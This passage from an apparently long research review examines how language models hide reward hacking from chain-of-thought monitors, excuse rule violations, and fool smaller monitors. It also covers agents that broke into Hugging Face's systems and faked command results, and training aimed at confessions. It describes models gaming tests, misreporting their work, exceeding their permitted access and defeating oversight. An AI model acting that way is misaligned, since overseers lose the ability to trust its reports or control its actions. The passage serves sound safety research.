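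Professed confusion leaves something out and also makes the choice look like an honest mistake, as if the bookkeeper had told the treasurer that she misread the rules. This is close to self-justification, although the model claims ignorance and does not argue that the oils were a good choice. Asking the trained model about the same burn when no user has expressed a belief would show whether the ignorance was feigned.

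The evidence for transfer is weaker than the plots make it look, because the researchers displayed the clearest of four runs. They claim only that training can go wrong this way, and don't estimate how often it does. They also tested models trained under the reasoning penalty on questions where the leak appeared in ordinary prose instead of a marked block. In that test, Qwen3-8B's hiding carried over to the unfamiliar tasks with faulty programs and leaked scores, but not to the one about agreeing with the user. Choosing the leaked answer takes no reasoning, so these tasks provide little evidence about misconduct that requires it.

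### Concealment without a judge

In all these experiments, a judge graded something the model wrote. A team at the UK AI Security Institute came across reasoning that concealed hacks even though no judge had graded what the model said about them. The team was using open models to try to reproduce an Anthropic experiment on the effects of learning to reward hack. It chose programming problems of which the model could solve fewer than 2%. The instructions described three ways to fool the tests, prohibited their use, and required the model's reasoning to be faithful to its output. Attempts earned reward for passing the tests and a smaller amount for putting the reasoning in the right format, and the models learned to hack despite the instructions.

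In March 2026 the team reported that whether a model's reasoning described a hack seemed to depend on a training setting called the KL penalty. The reasoning described the hack when there was no penalty, but when the penalty was applied, the model often reasoned as if it were solving the problem properly and then hacked in its code.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Developers use the penalty to hold a model near its earlier behaviour, which also helps to keep its writing readable. In simplified form, an attempt earns

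R − β · Σₜ log[ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where π₀ is the model before this training and β sets the strength of the penalty. Text that the earlier model would rarely have written costs reward, whatever it says.

A model that has just read an instruction not to cheat will rarely plan to cheat in its reasoning. Suppose the earlier model would do so once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model does so nine times in ten. With β at 0.02, the value the team used, the penalty for each such plan is roughly 0.02 × log 900, or 0.14. Passing the tests earned a reward of 4, so the penalty is far too small to stop the hacking. But if the hack works just as well without a written plan, the test reward does not favour writing one, and the 0.14 penalty is enough to favour leaving it out.

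Bland reasoning also raises the penalty on the code, because the earlier model would seldom follow an honest attempt at the problem with a hack. Concealment therefore lowers the total penalty only if it reduces the penalty on the reasoning by more than it raises the penalty on the code. The team's measurements are consistent with this, since the divergence in the reasoning was much lower in the unfaithful run than in one where the team had rewarded faithfulness. When the team applied the penalty to the code alone, unfaithful reasoning fell by about half, which suggests that the explanation is right but incomplete. An outside researcher deleted the reasoning from 20 attempts by one of the published models, and the model still hacked in all 20.

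Few runs support the finding. The March report relied on two comparisons, and the team declined to claim that the penalty was the cause. In June the team repeated the comparison with three random starting conditions for one model, Olmo-3-32B, and the reasoning was less faithful with the penalty each time. A second model, Qwen-2.5-32B, often reasoned unfaithfully without the penalty and almost always did with it, so leaving the penalty out does not guarantee faithful reasoning. A language model classified the reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. The same three hacks also worked on every problem, which makes them easy to memorize.

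The team found a simple but risky remedy, subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever the monitor judged the reasoning unfaithful. The same monitor then judged the reasoning faithful. Models that hacked openly showed more misaligned behaviour on separate tests than models that hid their hacking behind bland reasoning. The team suggests that a model which spells out its cheating may learn a broader lesson from it.

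It is unclear how much of this applies to commercial models. *DAPO* (2025), a published training recipe the team adapted, leaves out the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. The team notes that several open developers, including DeepSeek, use such a penalty, while the leading closed developers do not disclose whether they do.

In *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) tested the rule that reasoning stays readable unless a reward on its text conflicts with the reward for the outcome, and found that it held. In one experiment, a model had to track a series of coin flips, and a length penalty led it to use abbreviations that a monitor could not interpret. Rewards that did not conflict with the task left the reasoning clear. The KL result and the spillover from outputs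 both complicate this rule.

Taken literally, the rule implies that a model won't learn to hide misconduct in its reasoning if the developer never grades that reasoning. The Institute's team proposes to count implicit rewards as well, such as the KL penalty, which favors text the reference model would likely produce. The advantage that clean reasoning gets when a judge grades outputs should also count as an implicit reward.

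Spillover resembles human reputational pressure more closely than the KL penalty does, because it starts with a judge whose verdict affects the reward. The KL penalty compares the model with an earlier version of itself and does not assess its conduct, yet it can produce the same innocent-looking reasoning. Sanitised reasoning alone therefore does not show that a model has been under reputational pressure.

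### Evidence from larger training runs

OpenAI has looked for this kind of damage in its own large training runs and found little. Guan, Wang and colleagues accept in *Monitoring Monitorability* that pressure on final answers can spill over into the reasoning. They measured monitorability by multiplying the rate at which a monitor detects a behaviour when it is present by the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Random guessing scores 0.25. During the training of early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the average score rose at first and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex run. The score tended to rise and fall with the length of the reasoning.

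Two runs at one company are too few to settle the question, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, and an average over many evaluations could hide a loss of monitorability for one kind of misconduct. They saw such a loss when they deliberately penalised a model about the size of o4-mini for discussing three topics, including reward hacking, in its reasoning. Monitorability fell slightly, and in only one of 13 evaluations, the one with impossible coding tasks. The effect spread much less than in the Qwen experiments, perhaps because the penalised topics seldom came up in training.

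They also mention a few cases, without giving a count, in which text in an agent's final response fooled OpenAI's monitors. The text seemed meant to fool a reward model. These cases show that letting a monitor read more of a model's writing also exposes it to more of the model's attempts to persuade.

Grading only the output sometimes makes reasoning more informative. Earlier work had reported early gains in monitorability from training on tasks with checkable answers. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that these gains depended strongly on the training data. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained to repair faulty programs, with a reward based only on the tests it could see. The model learned to pass nearly all of those tests, often by storing the expected answers in a table, while its success on hidden tests levelled off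 at about 32%. Training methods meant to make the reasoning more faithful did not reduce this cheating, but they made the model disclose it in its reasoning.

### Public manner and private habit

A judge that grades only a model's outputs can still change its reasoning through two mechanisms, which correspond fairly well to two reasons a teacher who gives up swearing in class might also swear less elsewhere. First, she may stop swearing at home, though nobody there has ever objected, because she has one set of speech habits and practises the polite ones all day. Second, she may stop swearing under her breath because she has found that it makes a slip in front of the children more likely.

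There is some experimental evidence that public feedback changes what people think in private. In *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* (2022), Sarközi, Jütersonke and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with the statement that killing and eating animals is part of human nature. Participants did this in an anonymous survey, then in a laboratory where two other people supposedly judged their opinion, and again in an anonymous survey up to two weeks later. The judgements were prewritten and randomly assigned. Feedback did affect the later private ratings. The researchers had predicted that approval would strengthen an opinion, disapproval would weaken it and mixed feedback would have no effect, but mixed feedback had the strongest influence. This result does not support the simple account in which approval works like a reward.

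Social psychology distinguishes compliance, where people change what they say, from internalisation, where they change what they believe. The teacher may comply and still be as angry as ever. Similarly, when a chain of thought no longer mentions a hack, the change is in what the model writes, and the probes described earlier could still detect hacks from the activations after the text stopped mentioning them. No judge reads ungraded reasoning, but training still adjusts it piece by piece along with everything else in the attempt, whereas the head teacher's approval affects the teacher's thoughts only through her own experience of it.

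The comparison does not hold at all for the KL penalty, because the model kept its earlier style of reasoning when it began hacking and did not adopt a manner that anyone had approved.

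## Models that argue for their own violations, 2025–2026

Most of the penalised models hid their cheating by leaving it out of their reasoning. Over the same two years, other researchers found models that wrote arguments to justify wrong answers or rule violations. Such arguments may lead a monitor to approve an action it would otherwise have flagged.

### False reasons for wrong answers

In April 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models exam questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time, according to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026). In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often made up false justifications for those answers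 instead of mentioning the hints.

The two percentages measure omission, which can be fairly innocent. A student who has seen the answer key may still work through the problem properly and not mention the key. In a July 2026 paper that Exame also describes, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape a model's written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures. The results of the second experiment can't be excused this way, because sound working would not have led to a wrong answer.

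The second experiment rewarded models for picking the answer, so they earned nothing extra by writing a false justification. They may have written one because they imitate human text, in which an argument that the capital of Australia is Canberra rarely ends with the answer "Sydney". A model that has learned to answer "Sydney" will therefore tend to write something that leads to that answer.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) compares a chain of thought that argues for a conclusion already reached to a "defense attorney". It also cites agents trained with a reward model that graded each step of their reasoning. These agents could learn to write steps that the reward model rated as sound but that had no connection to the final answer. Reputational pressure is a plausible cause in this case, because the reward model graded the reasoning itself.

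In *Thought Crime* (2025), James Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate harmful answers that people had selected, with no judge scoring the models' own attempts. The fine-tuned models played down dangerous actions in their chains of thought. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) credits Chua's team with the first evidence that training on such data can spoil a model's later reasoning. Chua's team also warned that the change can be subtle, which makes it easy to mistake for honest deliberation.

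### Training a habit, then forbidding it

Howe and Carroll studied what happens when a developer accidentally trains a bad habit into a model with a faulty reward, then discovers the habit and adds an instruction forbidding it. The model's training and its instructions then favour different answers. Carroll had earlier helped to find excuses in the ungraded scratchpad of a model trained on simulated users' ratings, but that team had not counted the excuses.

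Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, in five settings. In the first, they rewarded the model for complying with 300 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that a model should refuse. The other four settings used two sets of ordinary choices. In one set, the model had to recommend either a guaranteed middling outcome or a gamble. In the other, it had to recommend either a reward now or a larger one later. They trained a separate model towards each option, so one learned to recommend caution and another learned to recommend risk on the same questions.

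Training lasted ten rounds. In each round, the model wrote 16 responses to every training prompt, with its reasoning and its answer in separately marked blocks. A scorer rated the responses, and training made the model more likely to write responses like the best one and less likely to write ones like the worst. For the harmful requests, the scorer was another copy of Llama, which rated compliance from 1 to 10. For the choices, a fixed rule gave one point for recommending the desired option and nothing otherwise. Howe and Carroll put no direct pressure on the reasoning, apart from a penalty for getting the format wrong.

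The training worked. The original model refused when a user asked how to rob a bank at gunpoint, but after four rounds of training, the model gave a step-by-step plan.

Howe and Carroll then tested each model on about 60 new prompts. The model's instructions now included a "constitution", a list of principles that required the opposite of what it had learned. For example, a model trained to recommend the immediate reward was given principles favouring the later one. The models followed the constitution less and less as training went on. They still discussed the principles, but concluded that the principles supported the answer they had learned to give.

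In one example, the constitution required the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate gain. It misread a principle about helpfulness as support for this choice, and dismissed a principle about creating value by saying "I may not even need it in a year". Another model argued that writing a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry, raising awareness and so helping to combat racism. Both models acknowledged the rule and argued that their conduct complied with it.

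### How much the excuses grew

To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). They gave this judge the constitution, the user's prompt, the model's reasoning and a list of warning signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. Two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had refused to score most of the harmful responses. The average score rose over training in all five settings.

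One of the authors checked the judge by scoring 50 examples on the same scale. The author and the judge gave the same score 27 times and came within a point of each other 46 times. Once they disagreed completely, with a 1 against a 5. Howe and Carroll then reduced the scale to two categories, 1–2 and 3–5, and calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

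Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.802, or 0.864 when the line was drawn between 3 and 4 instead.

The agreement is good, but all 50 examples came from the eighth round of one setting, in which a model was trained to prefer immediate rewards. The check therefore gives little evidence of how well Gemini judged the reasoning behind harmful answers. The human rater also knew what the experiment was meant to find.

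Howe and Carroll note that fully genuine reasoning declined closely in line with compliance, so the average score may have risen only because violations became more common. The share of violations that came with an excuse in each round would settle this, but the published scores combine all the test answers. The results are therefore solid evidence that these models excuse their violations, but weaker evidence that training made them more inclined to do so.

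In the four choice settings, the prompt also told the model to say what it believed the correct response was before going through the principles. That order was likely to encourage the model to interpret the principles in favor of its answer. Howe and Carroll acknowledge this concern and reply that the model already has the constitution in its prompt when it states its answer. They also tried simply instructing the models to follow the constitution. Compliance was better on average, but in most settings it still fell over training, and motivated reasoning usually still rose, though less smoothly. The order of the prompt therefore probably exaggerated the effect rather than creating it.

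Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once and report no error bars. With 60 test prompts, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The four choice settings partly make up for this, because the same pattern appeared in models trained in opposite directions on the same kinds of question. But all the models came from one small Llama model, and every training example rewarded the habit that the constitution later forbade. A real developer would be more likely to have a few bad examples among many good ones, and Howe and Carroll ask whether 5% bad examples would be enough to cause the problem.

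### The monitor that changed its mind

Howe and Carroll tested whether a model's reasoning can lead a monitor to approve a response it would otherwise reject. Their monitor, the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, judged whether each response was in line with the spirit of the constitution. It judged every response twice, once with the reasoning included and once with only the final answer. They counted the violations that the monitor caught from the answer alone but approved when it was also given the reasoning.

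The count rose over training in every setting. This is the clearest evidence that the excuses have some effect on the monitor's judgments, because the monitor had already shown it could recognise these particular violations.

As with the judge's scores, though, a rising count does not show that the excuses became more persuasive. If the reasoning misleads the monitor on one violation in five both before and after training, and violations rise from 5 prompts to 50, the count rises from 1 to 10. The count leaves out cases where the reasoning helped the monitor catch a violation it would have missed, so developers can't use it to judge whether showing the monitor the reasoning does more harm than good. It also does not rule out that a small model judges worse when it has more to read. Giving the monitor equally long reasoning that made no case for the answer would test this.

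When Howe and Carroll used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, the reasoning caused it to miss violations on at most two of about 60 prompts, regardless of how long training had lasted. This suggests that the weakness is limited to small monitors, but Howe and Carroll argue that developers commonly use small monitors because large ones cost too much to run on everything. Passing only suspicious cases to a larger monitor would not help if the reasoning kept the small one from flagging a violation. A developer could address this by running the small monitor both with and without the reasoning and passing on any case that either run flagged. This would catch every violation in Howe and Carroll's count, since the small monitor flagged all of them from the answer alone, but would produce more false alarms.

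Larger monitors may not be a lasting protection either, because the models that write the excuses are also improving. Exame reports that in a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a far stronger monitor missed more violations when it could read the full reasoning.

### Faithful but motivated

Howe and Carroll treat motivated reasoning and unfaithfulness as separate problems, because a chain of thought can accurately record one-sided reasoning. Either problem can occur without the other, as the coding assistant example from the beginning can illustrate.

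| | Even-handed reasoning | Motivated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The assistant compares the test with the specification, finds the test out of date and edits it for that reason. | It looks only for signs that the test is out of date, finds one and edits the test because of it. |
| **Unfaithful** | It writes a fair assessment of the test, but would have made the same edit whatever the assessment said. | It would have edited the test anyway, and writes a one-sided case for doing so. |

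Only the bottom-right case is self-justification as defined here, because its reasons did not produce the edit, whereas the one-sided search in the case above it did. A monitor could read the same words in both cases, so a chain of thought might mislead the monitor even if a developer could guarantee that it was faithful.

Howe and Carroll did not test whether a model's reasoning affected its answer. They could have done so by replacing the reasoning with a neutral passage and checking whether the answer changed. They guess that their tasks can be done without a chain of thought, in which case the reasoning may well have had no effect.

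Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for evidence of this kind in the activations of three small open models. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They labelled its reasoning motivated if it switched to the hinted option, aligned if it chose that option both with and without the hint, and resistant if it kept a different answer. They excluded every chain of thought that mentioned the hint, then trained probes to predict the label from the activations.

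One set of probes read the model's activations after it had processed the question but before it had written any reasoning. These probes could predict, to a modest degree, whether the reasoning would be motivated. They ranked a random motivated case above a random other case 65–82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They distinguished motivated cases from aligned ones about as well as a monitor based on GPT-5 nano that read the complete chain of thought. Probes that read the activations at the end of the reasoning did better than the monitor.

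This fits the idea that the model commits to an answer first and defends it afterwards, but does not prove it. A probe could do fairly well by recognising hard questions, on which a model is easier to sway. If the reasoning on those questions determined the answer, the probe would only have predicted where that reasoning was likely to lead.

Mirtaheri and Belkin's most effective hint was an answer written into the conversation as if the model had already given it. They then asked the model to explain its reasoning. This hint produced more cases of motivated reasoning than an expert's opinion did. People also often defend positions they have taken in public, but the instruction to explain an answer is itself a strong push towards defending it.

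The experiment involved no reward or judge. But the three models had already been through their developers' usual training, so the experiment cannot show what a model never trained on human approval would do.

### Bidders asked about their own lies

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to asking a model whether it believes its excuses. They had language models compete in a simulated market for contracts that neither bidder could honestly fulfil. In one scenario, a client wants an online clothing shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and a senior one could finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. The client sees only what the bidders say, so a bidder gains an advantage by hiding its weakness.

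GPT-4o played the client and chose the winner. In a separate role, it audited the bids by comparing each statement with the bidder's private facts. After a five-round session, a bidder learned the result, reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions, but its parameters stayed the same. Ying and colleagues tried three versions of this step. Bidders on the neutral path received no guidance, and those on the honest path received advice not to lie. Those on the deceptive path received advice that authorised and encouraged deception and ended with "Ethics are secondary to victory."

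From the beginning, the six bidding models told at least one falsehood in 84–94% of sessions with a single statement, even without permission to deceive. After one rewrite on the neutral path, they won far more often. GPT-5's win rate, for example, rose from 6% to 48%, and a larger proportion of its statements contained a falsehood.

Ying and colleagues then compared what bidders said about their own honesty with the auditor's findings. They measured recall, the share of auditor-identified deceptions that the bidder also acknowledged. On the neutral and honest paths, every model tested had perfect recall. On the deceptive path, recall fell to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.70 for Qwen3-Max-Preview. Neither bidder labelled an honest statement as deceptive.

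Ying and colleagues take the fall as evidence of rationalisation and self-deception, which I think goes too far. It happened only in bidders told to deceive, and a bidder with that instruction might not count a permitted tactic as deception. Two human experts agreed closely with GPT-4o about which statements were deceptive in a sample of 50 sessions, so the auditor was probably right about the facts. But whether a bluff counts as deception in a game that allows bluffing depends partly on the definition.

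Asking the bidder about the facts would be more revealing. If it promised delivery in 14 days but still says in private that it needs 21, it has the facts right, whatever it calls the promise. If it now says 14 in private too, even though it can see its true schedule, that would look much more like self-deception.

This part of the study was also small, with three models and ten scenarios, each run three times. If Ying and colleagues counted whole sessions, Gemini failed to acknowledge about ten deceptions out of 30. The bidders rewrote their instructions only once, so the experiment cannot support the claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace.

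The published excuses come from bidders that admitted to deceiving. Gemini called its false statement a necessary move to protect its profit, and Qwen said it was following its instructions to win. Kimi K2 preferred the word "bluffing" and called it normal in bargaining. Qwen's excuse was at least partly true, because the instructions in these sessions allowed deception. All three described their conduct accurately and still argued that it was acceptable, so a model can excuse its conduct without holding a false belief about the facts.

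The experiment also counts against a simple version of the reputational account. On all three paths, a client who could not check the facts decided who won. If pressure from such a judge were enough to make bidders lose track of their own lies, recall should have fallen on the neutral path as well. Bidders on the honest path were also warned that being caught would ruin their reputation, and they acknowledged every deception the auditor found. But the experiment included only one rewrite, which gave such pressure very little time to act.

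### Excuses without a judge

Howe and Carroll's four choice settings are the best evidence so far that training can lead a model to excuse itself even when no judge has rewarded its excuses. In these settings, a fixed rule checked which option the model recommended. As in the HarmBench setting, the trained habit conflicted with the constitution, and cognitive dissonance theory would predict excuses under such a conflict. The content of the habit seems to matter less, since excuses appeared both in models trained to recommend caution and in models trained to recommend risk.

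Another possible explanation is practice. A model rewarded for recommending immediate money will also get better at arguing for it. When the model is later given a constitution, it keeps arguing the same way and works the new principles in. The one-sided reasoning would then come from the training, and the conflict with the constitution would only turn it into an excuse. Testing the same models with no constitution, or with one that agreed with their training, would help to check this. If their reasoning were just as one-sided, practice would be the better explanation.

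Reputational pressure could also have shaped the model before the experiment. Howe and Carroll started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained, and a model that has learned to write for approving readers may keep doing so when nobody is scoring its reasons. The constitution itself also required the model to assess its planned response systematically, and people usually write that kind of assessment for a reader. A cleaner experiment would start from a base model and use only fixed rules as the reward.

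*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on long tasks with opportunities to cheat. One task was to build a small prediction model and report how well it performed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, read the script that would check its submission and saw that the script never loaded the prediction model. It then made up plausible scores and submitted an empty file. In its reasoning, it described this as prioritizing a valid submission because time was short.

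Among models whose reasoning was visible, 72% of cheating episodes came with an explicit rationale, usually about efficiency. Thaman suggests that the models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving. But a reason that a model gives before it acts may be its actual reason, which would make it a plan rather than an excuse. It would also help to know how often models give reasons for honest steps, since many explain almost everything they do.

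The instructions in Thaman's tasks did not mention cheating or oversight, so the quoted rationales are about saving time and effort. Howe and Carroll's models instead reinterpreted the principles they were breaking. This difference would be expected if models make excuses in response to rules, although a model can hardly reinterpret a rule it was never given.

In a real incident, agents sometimes broke rules without arguing that their actions were acceptable. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. According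 to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would help a shared effort to cheat on the test and were inclined to help their "peers".

One agent came closer to making an excuse. It had obtained credentials for a cloud computing service and noted that the agents' own message board did not prohibit using them on targets other than Hugging Face. It then apparently concluded that it was free to test what the credentials gave access to, although the other agents had no authority to permit this. But METR could publish only a paraphrase of this reasoning, and it marked the part about being free to look as uncertain.

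The agents wrongly believed that a model would read their records to judge whether they had solved each task in the intended way. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% of the records contained faked command results, though the cases METR saw were all small-scale. An excuse would have been little use to these agents, because the judge they imagined was looking for evidence that they had used a particular software flaw and would not have accepted a good reason for using something else.

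## Training that stops rewarding excuses, 2025–2026

If models make excuses because excuses earn reward, they should make fewer once that reward stops. In 2025 and 2026, researchers rewarded models for confessing, taught them to admit when a hint had influenced their answers, and told them during training that cheating was allowed. The researchers were trying to make models safer rather than test theories of self-justification, so they mostly measured hidden cheating or wider misbehaviour and did not count excuses.

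### A confession that costs nothing

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published in December 2025 by Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, describes training a model to follow its answer with a separate confession that reports whether it did anything wrong. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits there can lower the reward for the answer. A coding assistant that rewrites a failing test therefore keeps its reward for passing and earns more by reporting the edit.

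A simple calculation shows why the separation matters. Suppose a judge gives one point to any confession it accepts as honest. It catches a false denial with probability q and wrongly rejects a true admission with probability r. An admission then earns 1 − r on average and a denial earns 1 − q, so admitting the hack pays whenever

q > r

A judge that caught only 40% of false denials would be good enough, provided it rejected fewer than 40% of true admissions. But if admitting the hack also cost the model its task reward, T, and denying it did not, honesty would pay only when

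q − r > T

With T equal to 1, even a perfect judge could do no more than make the two options equal.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises OpenAI's result as a low rate of false negatives, meaning the confessions seldom left out misconduct. The reputational account predicts this, since the model no longer had anything to gain by looking innocent in its report. But OpenAI also began rewarding honesty, so the model may have learned what the new reward favoured. Testing a copy that wrote reports without being rewarded for them would help separate these explanations. At least one of the experiments also lacked a copy trained on the same tasks with no confession reward, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its comparison of confessions with chain-of-thought monitoring as preliminary.

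A model can confess only to misconduct it recognises, so the accuracy of its confession depends heavily on whether it can check its own work. An assistant that wrongly thinks its program is correct will sincerely report that it did the job. Increasing the reward for honesty won't help much if the model can't find the error.

Agents seem to have less trouble recognising blatant cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated. Two judge models, one of which (GPT-5.6 Sol) was also among the models being judged, agreed that the agent recognised the conflict between the test and the specification in its reasoning in 97% of episodes. In 34%, the agent itself called its approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. The agents were less open with users. GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed the problem at least partly in 61% of its cheating episodes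 but explained it clearly in only 18%, and in 31% it knew about the conflict and disclosed nothing.

Confession training may also avoid the self-deception that Carlsmith feared training against lie detectors could cause. A judge that compares the confession with a record of what the model did would penalise a false report whether or not the model believed it. This protection is weaker when the facts are open to interpretation. If a model reports that it changed a test because the test was out of date, it has admitted the edit but kept the excuse, and the judge has to decide whether the test really was out of date.

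### Teaching a model to admit what swayed it

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned a model before reinforcement learning and left the reward unchanged. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct multiple-choice exam questions with cues pointing to wrong answers, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a cue changed the answer but the reasoning did not mention it, they had Claude 4 Sonnet edit the reasoning the model had written without the cue so that it admitted the cue's influence. They then fine-tuned the model on these edited examples, using two of their seven cues.

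The researchers then trained the model using reinforcement learning with a deliberately faulty reward. On 90% of the questions, the model earned reward for choosing the wrong answer that the cue pointed to. The reward did not depend on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The researchers compared the resulting model with an ordinary model and with one they had first trained to ignore cues. The figures below are averages for the five cues not included in the fine-tuning.

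| Preparation | Admitted the cue, before → after reinforcement learning | Undetected hacks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 9% → 88% |
| Trained to ignore cues | 4% → 1% | 2.5% → 99% |
| Trained to admit cues | 43% → 94% | 6% → 6% |

All three models ended up following the cues at least 99% of the time. Training a model to admit using the cues did not stop it from cheating, but most of its cheating remained visible. The model trained to ignore the cues initially looked best but ended up worst, because the faulty reward taught it to use them again after it had almost stopped mentioning them.

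Siegel and Turpin report that the ordinary model rationalised the cued answer instead of admitting that it was gaming the evaluation. The models in Chen's similar experiment had done much the same. Nobody graded the reasoning in either experiment, so imitation of human writing may explain both results.

Admissions rose from 43% to 94% even though they earned no reward. Turpin and colleagues suggest that the earlier fine-tuning made it easier for the model to learn the hack by reasoning about it openly. Their averages allow a rough check. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model followed an unfamiliar cue on about 10% of questions and admitted it in 43% of those cases. On the remaining questions, it wrongly claimed to be using the cue about 3% of the time. Reasoning that cited the cue therefore led to the cued answer in roughly 60% of cases, compared with about 6% for other reasoning.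 Since only the cued answer earned reward, training would have strongly favoured reasoning that cited the cue.

The ordinary model almost never cited the cue at first, so it probably learned to follow cues silently before reasoning that cited them could become common. Once silent reasoning led to the cued answer just as reliably, admitting the cue's influence no longer had any advantage. Two models trained on the same reward could end up with opposite habits because one already admitted using cues more often when training began.

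The admissions also became less informative. At one point during reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model distinguished fairly well between answers the cue had changed and answers it had not, with a balanced accuracy of 77% (guessing would give 50%). Later it almost always reported using the cue, and balanced accuracy fell to 57%. Those reports were accurate in a setting where the cue nearly always determined the answer, but a developer would learn little from a model that always reports using the cue. The model also sometimes reported a bias towards the first options it had considered, which may have been real or invented.

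Undetected hacks rose to 15% in the fine-tuned model and 63% in the ordinary one for three cues that the researchers left out of a second round of reinforcement learning. The benefit of fine-tuning therefore extended to these cues, though they were similar to the ones included. Turpin and colleagues also warn that on harder tasks, encouraging a model to write about exploits may lead it to find some it would otherwise have missed.

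### Is a confession another performance?

A sceptic can object that a model rewarded for confessing is still writing what its judge likes, as it did when a rater scored its answers. When users pressed Claude 1.3, it apologised for mistakes it had not made, and a model could learn to sound contrite in the same way.

The usual reply is that honesty is easier, as *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* argues. A model that confesses truthfully only has to report what it did, while one that lies has to invent an account that fits whatever evidence the judge can see. If this is right, accuracy is the easiest way to earn the judge's reward, and a developer need not care whether the model is only trying to earn it. But this depends on the judge having evidence. A judge that sees only the confession can't check it, just as the raters could not check the passage, and may reward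 whatever sounds frank.

A model that confesses accurately to satisfy its judge could stop when it expects a different judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested whether honesty depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. The experimenters trained a model on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. By the end of this training, the model broke an explicit promise 87% of the time. Other documents reversed the two preferences, and the paper concludes from the comparison that honest behaviour depended on beliefs about the grader. The experiment did not concern confessions, but the same method could show whether a model keeps confessing once it believes the judge prefers denials.

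Models that learned to confess by imitation, with no judge scoring them, provide better evidence on the other side. In self-report fine-tuning, a model reads short conversations in which an assistant answers a factual question, falsely half the time, and then says truthfully whether it lied. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, 2026) reports that models trained this way also revealed hidden objectives when questioned. Detection reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. The untrained model lied under the same questioning and scored 0. Honesty about trivia therefore carried over to hidden objectives, which a habit of pleasing one particular judge would not explain. However, the questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of those objectives, so some admissions were far from complete.

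Chaurasia, Tan and Li note that a model trained with this method makes more factual mistakes on questions like those in its training examples. This is unsurprising, because half of the examples contain a false answer for the model to imitate. *Split Personality Training* avoids this problem by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that is switched off when the model answers normally. Training the reporter therefore cannot change those answers, although a judge's preferences could still distort what the reporter writes.

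### Permission to cheat

Anthropic changed the training instructions instead of the reward. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which described models that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated situations. The models pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because training on one narrow kind of misconduct leads to many other kinds. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct did not follow. This was the most reliable remedy the team tried.

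The method is called inoculation prompting, a name Daniel Tan and colleagues proposed in *Inoculation Prompting*. The paper gives the example of a model trained only on Spanish answers written in capitals. If the training instructions say "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English when the instruction is removed.

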